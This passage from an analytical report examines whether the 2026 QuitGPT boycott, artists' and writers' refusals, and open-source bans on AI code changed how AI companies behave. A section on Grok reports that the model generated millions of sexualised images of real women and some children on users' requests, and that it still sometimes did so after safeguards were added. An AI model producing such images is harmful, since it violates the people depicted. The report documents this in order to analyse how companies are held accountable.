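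## Did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT change OpenAI's conduct?

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI lab, began in early February 2026 as a political protest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a group that supports President Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing, that this donation sparked the campaign (*Raving Against the Machine*). Others joined over immigration enforcement. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a system that ran on an OpenAI model.

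QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop donating to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. OpenAI could have met this demand without changing any of its tests or safeguards. QuitGPT also accused OpenAI of harming the environment and abandoning its mission. Safety became a large part of the campaign only at the end of the month, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

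### The Pentagon agreement

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and in February the Pentagon pressed it to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight. On February 27, the talks failed and Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

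OpenAI had already won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the previous June, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The anger in February seems to have come from the contrast with Anthropic, which had just given up a contract on principle.

OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against automating high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract extracts it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". They ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. However, data brokers sell records of where people go, what they read online and how they spend money, and American agencies can often buy these records without a warrant. If purchased data did not count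 as private, the Pentagon could have used a model to combine it into profiles of millions of people without breaking the contract.

### What users did that weekend

The best evidence on users' behaviour comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday, February 28, and averaged three times the usual level from Saturday to Tuesday. Lee gives only percentages, so it's hard to tell how many people removed the app, and removing it doesn't cancel a subscription.

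US downloads of ChatGPT also fell, by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, after growing by 14% on Friday. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday.

Actual use changed much less. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than the week before. People use ChatGPT for work and study, so some of the weekend drop was probably routine. Sensor Tower also found that visits to the website were down 17% on the previous week, but going by the dates it gives, it compared a Sunday with a Monday, which would exaggerate the fall. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

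Claude gained from the dispute. It reached first place in Apple's American App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But it had already climbed about a hundred places, from 124th on January 28, before the final week of the dispute. ChatGPT stayed in second place in the App Store, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

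Some of Claude's new users were rewarding Anthropic rather than punishing OpenAI. American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday, when most of the news was about Anthropic's refusal, and by 51% on Saturday. In-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and 25% on those days. A buycott like this might encourage other labs to refuse a customer, but it would have to be large to make up for the lost revenue. Replacing $200 million would take about 830,000 new subscribers each paying $20 a month for a year.

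QuitGPT recommended services from companies other than Anthropic. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* lists Google's Gemini and three smaller services, Confer, Alpine and Lumo, among the recommendations. The campaign strongly advised against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

### How many people took part

The organisers' figures are much larger than anything Sensor Tower's data can confirm, and they count different things:

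| Claim | Period | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17,000 | February | People who signed a pledge saying they had cancelled or would cancel |
| 700,000, then 1.2 million | February | People who had "joined" the boycott |
| 1.5 million | Around March 1 | People who cancelled, shared a boycott message or signed up |
| 2.5 million | Early March | People who had "taken action" |
| 4.5 million | Later in 2026 | People who joined through social media or the petition |
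| 200,000 | Later in 2026 | Subscriptions cancelled because of the campaign |

The February totals of 700,000 and 1.2 million appear in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the 2.5 million to a banner on the campaign's website, which described it as an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". The total could therefore include people who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT, and anyone who both shared a post and signed the petition might be counted twice.

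People who repeated these totals often described them as cancellations. In the introduction to its interview with the organisers, Psst.org says the campaign got over four million people to cancel subscriptions. In the interview itself, the organisers put cancellations at just over 200,000, less than 5% of the 4.5 million people they say joined.

The organisers also say that uninstalls rose by almost 600%, twice Sensor Tower's figure, and that the cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so there is no public share price to show such a fall. The organisers presumably multiplied the lost subscription revenue by some ratio of company value to revenue. Psst.org says it did not verify the organisers' figures.

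The estimate of 200,000 cancellations is plausible, but only OpenAI could check it. That many cancellations would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover. If 4% of the 50 million subscribers left in a normal month, OpenAI would lose 200,000 every three days.

### What changed in the contract

On Monday, March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new wording. The changes concerned surveillance:

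| Subject | Terms published February 28 | After the March 2 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Included in the ban |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Not excluded | Excluded unless there is a new agreement |
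| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Same |
| Technical safeguards | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards and staff | Same |

The new language was a concession on safety practice, since it limited what a customer could do with a model. It also addressed a weakness, the missing reference to purchased data. But the Pentagon had not yet signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it.

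Lawyers disagreed about how much the new wording would achieve. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought it was a significant improvement with respect to surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in government contracts, agreed that it was better but thought the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". An agency might target a foreigner abroad, collect that person's messages with Americans, and later search them for an American's name. American agencies have long called such collection "incidental", and a court might agree that nobody had intentionally surveilled the American.

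Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, pointed out that "tracking" and "monitoring" may imply watching someone over time. The Pentagon could argue that the ban does not cover a single question, such as which people visited a mosque and then booked a flight. Carson also noticed that the clause on purchased data describes what the Pentagon "understands" the ban to mean, whereas a contract would more naturally just state the ban.

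The new sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". A lawyer for the Pentagon could read this as banning only surveillance that is already illegal, but critics were worried about legal surveillance. OpenAI has published only extracts, so unpublished clauses could strengthen or weaken the disputed ones. Altman's explanations during the week did not settle the matter, and The Intercept (2026) called the company's messaging "muddled".

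OpenAI argues that it does not have to rely on the contract's wording alone. Its models run on its own cloud systems, where it can use *classifiers* (programs that flag forbidden requests). It also says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. These protections would help most against obvious abuse. A classifier may be unable to tell whether a list of names came from a lawful investigation of foreigners or from a data broker's file on Americans. OpenAI would also be less willing to end the contract over a clause if it expected to lose in court.

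The amendment did not change the terms on weapons, although the campaign had accused OpenAI of agreeing to "killer robots". The contract's ban on models independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says its models could not power fully autonomous weapons anyway, because such weapons would need a model running on the device.

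### Why OpenAI amended the contract

There is good evidence that criticism led to the amendment, which came three days after the deal. Axios reports that Altman approached Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to rework the contract after a widespread backlash. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

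It is much less clear how much the departing users contributed, because OpenAI came under other pressure in the same few days as the cancellations. Its staff were unhappy, and almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter, Townhall reported. Lawyers were pointing out flaws in the published extracts, and journalists were asking about surveillance. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

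The amendment closed a specific gap involving data from brokers, whereas QuitGPT had asked for an end to political donations and its newer supporters were worried about surveillance and weapons in general. The Atlantic had reported that Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down over the same issue, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. Experts and employees were most likely to notice this gap and explain how to close it, though users may have made fixing it more urgent.

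The amendment also required only small concessions, so fairly weak pressure could have been enough to secure it. Altman had already said that he shared Anthropic's worries, so OpenAI gave up little by writing them down more clearly. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier and had reason to keep another. One of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon really had no plans to use the models for mass surveillance, it lost nothing by agreeing.

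Altman's message to staff is the closest thing to an internal explanation. In the passages Axios quotes, he discusses how the deal looked but doesn't mention lost customers. That fits Brayden King's finding that companies respond to boycotts that damage their reputation, even when sales hold up. But cancellations may still have mattered, because OpenAI could track them as they happened, and an executive who saw them rising might well prefer to talk about principles.

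FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* dates the campaign's biggest demonstration, outside OpenAI's headquarters, to March 3, the day after Altman announced the amendment. The demonstration itself therefore cannot have contributed to the amendment, but the organisers had planned it beforehand, so the prospect of it may have worried the company a little.

Without the public criticism, OpenAI would probably have kept its original wording, at least for a while. But objections from the same experts, employees and journalists might well have led it to change the wording even if nobody had cancelled.

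### Users and subscribers by December

The boycott did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) gives figures of 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers as of February 27, just before the Pentagon deal became public. In early December, OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers.

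Subscriptions did not quite double, because the December total includes business plans, as Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* adds that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. On that basis the comparable figure for February is about 59 million:

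| | February 2026 | December 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 900 million | 1.2 billion | 33% |
| Paying consumers and business users | 59 million | 100 million | About 70% |

ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott. But if the campaign led 200,000 subscribers to cancel and none came back, OpenAI has since added about 200 subscribers for each one it lost.

TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users in mid-2026, about seven months later than OpenAI had hoped. The boycott did not cause OpenAI to miss its target, because the deadline was the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed. Growth had already slowed from about 50 million weekly users a month between February and October 2025 to about 25 million a month from then until February 2026. TNW blames competition from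 Gemini and cheaper Chinese models.

ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot users was above 50% until January. By the end of May it was 46.4%, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). This loss is not clear evidence that the boycott had a lasting effect, because Gemini gained too, and Google had no part in the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, also emphasizes people choosing Gemini.

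Claude's growth is more suggestive. It had 245 million monthly users by the end of May, a little over a fifth as many as ChatGPT. The publicity in February introduced Claude to many people who had never tried it, and some of them presumably stayed. But Anthropic was also releasing products that businesses liked, and Claude had already been climbing the App Store rankings for weeks, so the dispute can't account for all of its growth.

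OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November, around the time the company dismissed three safety researchers. Landymore reports that insiders blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2 and customers who had stopped increasing their spending. The December figures for users and subscribers also show no sign of a large second wave of users leaving, though they would not reveal a small one.

### What the campaign asked for next

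QuitGPT continued after the amendment, and by June it had become a youth-led movement concerned with OpenAI's power and its plans to sell shares to the public, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026). Students in Minnesota planned clubs in their high schools, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a QuitGPT rave.

In the Psst.org interview, the organisers say they still want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and the industry's political funds. They also want OpenAI to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They say they will end the boycott only after verifying that OpenAI has met these demands, so they evidently did not think the March amendment was enough.

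Adding demands makes a boycott harder to settle. In early February OpenAI could have ended the campaign with a promise about donations. Now that there are more demands, changing the surveillance terms would win back only participants who cared mainly about surveillance, and they have no obvious way to tell the company that this was their main concern. Outsiders also couldn't verify the change, because they can't inspect a classified network.

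In an offshoot of the campaign, a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year. The contract brings in as much revenue as about 4,200 individual subscribers, so persuading the university to cancel it could reduce OpenAI's revenue more than persuading all 500 signatories to cancel their own subscriptions.

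The organisers have not asked OpenAI to test its models more thoroughly, publish more results or delay a release, and OpenAI promised none of these things in its March update. Its commitments to run the models in the cloud, keep its safeguards in place and involve its own staff were already in the terms it published on February 28, so they can't be concessions to the backlash. The change that followed the boycott was therefore a limit on one customer's use of the models. Even if OpenAI had improved its testing later in the year, it would be hard to credit a campaign that never asked for it. Safety improvements might be easier to credit to a boycott over the dangers of the technology itself, such as the one the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026).

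### Grok's sexualised images

A scandal over Grok a month before the Pentagon deal led to a change in the model's safeguards, but for different reasons. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

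Grok's users did not leave in large numbers. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, Reuters reported. Sensor Tower put its worldwide share below 5% by the end of May, but that figure covers many countries where Grok was never popular, so it doesn't show that people abandoned it. Some of the publicity may have attracted users who wanted to make such images.

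On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, which critics said merely turned abuse into a premium feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On January 12, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general announced a separate investigation on January 14. X then said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

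The order of events suggests that regulators mattered far more than customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access and restored it after the company promised better safeguards, which worked much like a conditional refusal. A government can refuse in this way on behalf of a whole country, including people who would have kept using the tool. The threat of a large fine also gave X a reason to act regardless of how its users felt.

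In February, Reuters journalists found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people despite the new safeguards, even after the journalists told it that those people had not consented. But the restrictions changed what the model would do for ordinary users, so they were a broader change in safety practice than new terms for one customer.

Boycotts are least likely to work against a misuse that paying customers enjoy. Most of the people harmed by the images made with Grok were not the ones making them. A woman whose photograph a stranger had altered could not stop the stranger by cancelling her own account, and the stranger did not want to cancel. ChatGPT's users were also mostly protesting on behalf of others, but they had no stake in the deal they objected to, so they gave up little by leaving.

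## What have artists and writers gained by refusing AI?

Illustrators, comic artists and novelists have refused generative AI more publicly than people in most other professions. AI companies trained their models on these people's published work, usually without asking, and customers can now use the models instead of commissioning an artist. Objections from artists and writers have led to convention bans, union contracts and changes in drawing software, but few of these concessions came from AI companies.

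### How many artists refuse

For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 answered posts in online communities and had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. About three-quarters of the respondents earned their living mainly from art.

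Of these artists, 85% never used generative AI in their work, 88% never used it to make images, and 99% disliked it. A few used chatbots for chores such as finding marketing keywords. Others had tried image generators early on and stopped, either because the results were poor or because they learned where the training images came from. Although most refused to use AI, 45% still came across AI-generated images in their practice every day. Some clients sent such images as a starting point for a commission.

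The 85% figure probably overstates how many artists refuse. Jiang and colleagues warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong complaints and put off those who didn't mind AI. Most respondents also came through the online contacts of the first author, a professional illustrator. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), only one of 50 respondents reported using no AI in their creative process, although 27 put its share at 25% or less. The true figure for artists could be almost anywhere between the two surveys' results.

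Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at artists' reasons in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. They interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Only one made a living mainly from art. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. The recruitment notice invited people with positive or negative views, but mostly sceptics replied. The artists' main objections were that companies had trained models on art without permission and that employers would use the models to replace artists. One artist felt guilty about once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept.

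Some of these refusals were conditional. A fan artist said AI would feel "a lot more ethical" if companies asked for consent, though she also worried that people would use the models to make sexual or derogatory images. The second concern is one of the few in the interviews that a safeguard could address. Another artist, who had stopped posting art online to keep it out of training data, would not trust a company to respect an opt-out. A lab might win back the fan artist by licensing its training data, but the other artist would also need a way to check what the lab had used.

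Artists are too few to reduce a lab's revenue much by not subscribing. In the survey, 85% of respondents is about 321 people. If each would otherwise have paid $20 a month, labs lose about $77,000 a year. Artists have much more influence over the people who buy, exhibit and publish art than over AI labs.

### Where buyers refuse too

About a third of the surveyed artists said their clients or bosses discouraged generative AI, about a third said they encouraged it, and 32% reported neither. Some chose "neither" because they got mixed messages. For example, one illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while the advertising business was more relaxed.

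Most of those who reported discouragement were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations. One illustrator called getting caught with AI art "a death sentence" and said that art directors "will blacklist immediately". Such a threat can work even if art directors catch few offenders. If AI would save an illustrator $3,000 worth of time a year but getting caught would cost them $40,000 in commissions, a 7.5% chance of getting caught would cancel the saving. Potato farmers had a similar reason to avoid NewLeaf when they feared that buyers would reject the crop.

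Conventions, where many artists sell their work, have also banned AI art. Since at least 2024, San Diego Comic-Con had let exhibitors in its art show display AI images if they labelled them and did not sell them. According to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*, artists noticed the rule in January 2026 and complained, and the convention banned AI art from the show within 24 hours. Tiana Oreglia, an artist who had written to the organisers, said the art show's organiser told her he couldn't change the policy until artists pressured the office.

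This is good evidence that the complaints caused the ban, even though the organiser's explanation is second-hand. The rule had stood for two years, and Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* gives no other reason for the sudden change. But Comic-Con gave up very little by banning AI art, because exhibitors already couldn't sell it in the show, and its Artists' Alley, where artists rent tables, had already banned it.

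GalaxyCon, Dragon Con and Emerald City Comic Con had made similar moves, according to Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026). In September 2025 Dragon Con's organisers called the police to escort out a vendor who was selling AI art. But Oreglia still saw AI images on sale in the dealers' hall at another convention.

Large companies that buy creative work have their own rules on AI. NBCUniversal's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) requires production staff to get the studio's written approval before using a generative AI tool, which restricts individual workers but lets the studio approve as much AI as it likes. The publisher Hachette requires authors to disclose their use of AI. In March 2026 it withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after accusations that the text was partly AI-generated. The author, Mia Ballard, denied being personally responsible.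 The book had sold only about 1,800 copies in Britain, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, so the case doesn't show what a publisher would do about a bestseller.

Enforcement also harms artists who don't use AI. The artists in both studies described false accusations, often based on details such as badly drawn hands. Some now record themselves drawing to prove they did the work. As image generators improve, visual clues become less reliable, so buyers who want human-made art have to rely more on such recordings or on trust.

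### Where employers want AI

Artists in regular employment were more likely to face pressure to use AI. One worker's former boss said "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", even though every department using it had reported that it did some things much worse. Another worker said management encouraged AI so strongly that it felt mandatory.

An employee who refuses to use AI risks losing their salary. If a designer earns $60,000 a year and refusing raises the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, the expected cost is up to $6,000 a year. A freelancer can more easily look for clients who share the objection, and one comic artist in the survey had built a clientele partly by not using AI. Only 12% of the respondents belonged to a union, and 57% thought AI had weakened artists' individual bargaining power.

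Even a formal right to refuse may not protect someone's job. In 2023, Hollywood actors won a rule that producers must get their consent before making a *digital replica*, a computer-generated copy of an actor's voice or appearance. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, says that a producer can decline to hire someone who withholds consent: "The short answer is yes." The rule gives actors notice, so they can decide before taking the job, but an actor who needs the work may still have to agree.

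### What Hollywood's unions won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents Hollywood's screenwriters, got stronger terms by refusing to work. Its members struck for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers. They also struck over pay and staffing, so AI was only part of the settlement. The table compares the three AI demands listed by the law firm McGuireWoods with the terms in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

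| Demand in 2023 | 2023 contract | Added in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI does not count as a writer, and companies can't make writers use it | Nothing |
| AI text can't be source material | AI text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay, and companies must disclose it | Nothing |
| Companies can't use scripts to train AI | No ban, but the union may argue that training breaks the contract or the law | Written notice when a company licenses scripts for training |

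The rule on source material reduces what a studio can save by having AI write the first draft. Without the rule, a studio could have had a model generate a screenplay and then paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, that writer counts as the screenplay's first writer. Writers may still use AI if the company agrees, so the contract protects those who refuse without requiring others to refuse.

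The writers made the least progress on training, the demand that would have affected labs most. In December 2024 the union wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies, asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. Members approved the 2026 contract with 90.38% of the vote. According to WGA's summary, it lets the union request a discussion of any training licence, including payment for writers. But that provision doesn't cover a lab that trains on scripts without a licence.

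Hollywood's animators got less. Their 2024–2027 contract requires studios to tell them about AI use and lets them suggest other tools, but *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reports that they can't opt out of using generative AI. Matt Braly, creator of the series *Amphibia*, objected that a studio could give storyboard artists an AI-generated script and have them fix it for no extra pay. Cartoon Brew reports that the contract passed with 76.1% of the vote, compared with 99% for the writers' 2023 deal.

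The animators settled without a strike, which may partly explain the difference. But they had less leverage to begin with, and their union argued that larger unions had also failed to solve the problem through contracts alone. The union planned to lobby for legislation and for tax incentives that favour human-made work.

### Authors, publishers and labels

Most book authors are self-employed and have no union contract with their publishers. In June 2025, more than 70 authors published an open letter on Lit Hub, *Against AI*, asking American publishers to make seven pledges. The pledges included not releasing books written with AI tools built on authors' work without permission, not replacing staff with AI, and hiring only human audiobook narrators. Over 1,100 more people signed within a day.

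The letter had little visible effect at first. *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports that NPR contacted five publishers and got one reply before its deadline. Simon & Schuster said it took the concerns seriously and was protecting its authors' intellectual property, but it didn't make the pledges. The signatories had promised only that their future contracts would reflect their beliefs "to every extent possible". A threat to take their next books elsewhere would have been more serious, because they included Colleen Hoover and Emily Henry, whose books sell in the millions.

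Authors had already made some progress through individual contracts. Rioghnach Robinson, one of the letter's organisers, said many contracts now had clauses meant to keep books out of training data. Such a clause binds the publisher but can't stop a lab from getting the book some other way.

Lawsuits can affect the labs directly. In the week of the letter, federal judges ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta in two cases about training on books, although companies could still be liable if they had obtained the books illegally. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. It settled because it faced much larger damages at trial, and it would have faced them whether or not the authors used Claude.

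Authors can now label a book to show that they wrote it themselves. The Authors Guild, an American association of writers, began certifying members' books as "Human Authored" in January 2025 and opened the scheme to other authors in early 2026. It charges non-members $10 a title. Members have used the label on thousands of books. The Society of Authors runs a similar scheme in Britain, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*.

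Both schemes rely on authors' honesty. The Authors Guild verifies who the authors are but takes their word for how they wrote the book. Authors may use AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. A novelist who pays for ChatGPT and plans every chapter with it can still use the label, so the number of certified books is a poor measure of how many authors refuse AI. The Society of Authors called its scheme "an important sticking plaster", according to a Guardian editorial quoted by Currier (2026).

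### What software makers changed

Artists can also pressure the companies that make their drawing software. The clearest success came in 2022, when the Japanese company Celsys planned to add an image generator to its drawing program, Clip Studio Paint. It announced the feature on November 29 and dropped it on December 2. In *Clip Studio Paint will no longer implement an image generator function* (2022), Celsys apologised, said it had dropped the feature because of users' feedback, and listed their complaints. Users said that image generators exploited other artists' work, and feared that people would assume anything made with the program was AI-generated.

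The evidence for what caused this concession is unusually good, because Celsys reversed a specific plan within three days and explained why. However, it ruled out only image generators "that present this kind of concern", which might not include one trained entirely on licensed art.

Procreate, a popular iPad drawing app, promised in August 2024 never to add generative AI. Its chief executive, James Cuda, spoke out after getting many questions about the subject, according to Fortune (2024). Users' concerns probably influenced the timing of the announcement, but Cuda also said he hated the technology, and Procreate had no announced AI feature to withdraw. The pledge was also good marketing. Cartoon Brew's *Procreate Pledges To Avoid Generative AI Features In Its Apps* notes that other makers of creative software were rushing to add AI, so Procreate could appeal to artists who disliked that.

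Adobe, which makes Photoshop, gave artists a narrower assurance. In June 2024 many customers read an update to its terms of use as permission to train AI on their files. After an outcry, Adobe rewrote the terms within weeks to rule this out, and said it had never trained AI on customers' files. The protest clearly prompted the new wording, but if Adobe was telling the truth, its practice stayed the same. It also kept adding generative AI to its products. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, one illustrator had stopped using Adobe's tools for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work, and a graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop.

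These companies had reason to listen because artists are their main customers and can switch to a competitor's drawing program. A lab that sells a general-purpose model to banks, programmers and students depends much less on artists.

### Did any of this change safety practice?

Most of these gains concern consent, credit, labelling or pay. A convention ban changes what exhibitors may show, and a "Human Authored" label identifies a book as written by a person, but neither changes how a lab tests a model or what the model will do. The writers' contract binds studios, and Celsys, Procreate and Adobe are not labs as this report uses the term.

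Artists and writers mostly wanted control over their work and payment for it, rather than safer models. In a survey of 13,574 British authors, 91% wanted labs to get permission before training on their work, 96% wanted fair payment and 87% wanted credit, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. About 81% would welcome a collective licence, which would give labs more human writing to train on.

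In a few cases, however, creators' objections affected labs' safeguards. Music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement in which the company promised to keep the filters it already used to prevent this and apply them to future models. These filters mainly protect copyright.

A dispute over OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, was more directly about safety. After its release in autumn 2025, users made videos that imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, and in October he, the union, talent agencies and OpenAI jointly announced that the company had strengthened its safeguards against copying people's voices and appearances. This improved safety practice, since impersonation can harm anyone, and it is fairly clear from the joint announcement that Cranston's complaint contributed.

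But Cranston was objecting to what other people did with Sora, and whether he used it himself made no difference. He was famous, belonged to a union and might have been able to sue. An illustrator who quietly declines to use Sora has none of these advantages, and OpenAI may never learn the illustrator's reasons.

None of these disputes led a lab to announce more thorough testing before a release, or a delay.

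## What have programmers gained by refusing AI?

Programmers matter much more than artists to the labs' income, because writing code is one of the main uses of AI that businesses pay for. A mass refusal by programmers would cost the labs more, but it would also be harder to achieve, because AI tools do much of a programmer's work well, and employers often pay for the tools and want staff to use them. Programmers have refused most openly in open-source projects, which publish their code and let anyone propose changes. Volunteers do much of the work on these projects, and they are freer than employees to set their own rules.

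### Open-source bans

Outsiders usually propose a change to an open-source project by opening a *pull request*, a set of edits that the project's *maintainers* accept or reject. Some projects reject any that contain AI-written code. Three of the best-known bans are these:

| Project | Rule | Main reasons | Enforcement | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | No content made with AI assistance (April 2024) | Copyright, quality, ethics | Mostly trust | No known repeal |
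| NetBSD, an operating system | No AI-generated code without written approval from the core team (May 2024) | Licensing | Contributors must check where code came from | No known repeal |
| QEMU, a program that simulates computers | No contributions that include or derive from AI output (June 2025) | Licensing | Contributors certify their right to submit code, and reviewers reject suspected AI output | Still listed in October 2026, despite a proposal to relax it |

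The licensing worry is that a model trained on other people's code may reproduce some of it. QEMU's *Code provenance* requires contributors to certify that they have the legal right to submit each change. Suppose a model produces a 40-line function that closely matches one in a program whose licence is incompatible with QEMU's. A contributor who has never seen that program would certify the change in good faith, and QEMU might later have to remove the function and everything built on it.

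These bans are conditional refusals. Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved* that Gentoo's council had voted unanimously for its ban and could revisit it for a tool that raised no "copyright, ethical and quality concerns". Berrangé proposed QEMU's ban in *docs* and thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax". A lab could largely meet these conditions by training a coding model only on code with suitable licences.

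QEMU's developers began to reconsider without any such concession. In May, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* that AI be allowed for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. He argued that the tools had improved, that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and that companies such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. Another developer, Peter Maydell, was least keen on AI-written documentation, because code has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers can catch mistakes in documentation.

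Libreboot makes free software for starting up computers. In November it replaced its total ban on AI-generated contributions with a policy of reducing them and allowing exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

Other projects are still adopting or considering bans. In the autumn, a developer of the mapping program QGIS proposed a strict ban. On November 11, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 22 projects with bans, including the browser engine Servo and the programming language Zig.

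Even a strict ban may barely reduce the labs' revenue. QEMU lets contributors use AI for research and debugging if none of the output ends up in their contributions, so they may still pay for a subscription. The search engine Meilisearch bans AI-generated content in contributions from outsiders, but not from its own staff. The maintainers of another of the 22 projects, a collection of add-ons for Claude, clearly have no objection to Claude itself. They refuse AI-assisted pull requests because they were getting too many.

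### Reviewers' time

Many of the newer restrictions have more to do with the time it takes to review AI-written code than with licensing. Suppose an AI agent writes a change in two minutes and a maintainer needs half an hour to check it. A contributor who submits ten changes has spent 20 minutes and created five hours of work for someone else.

*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes contributors to the database project Apache DataFusion who opened more than ten pull requests in a day. When Lamb commented on a change, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. DataFusion limited the number of open pull requests and wrote guidelines for using AI, but didn't ban it.

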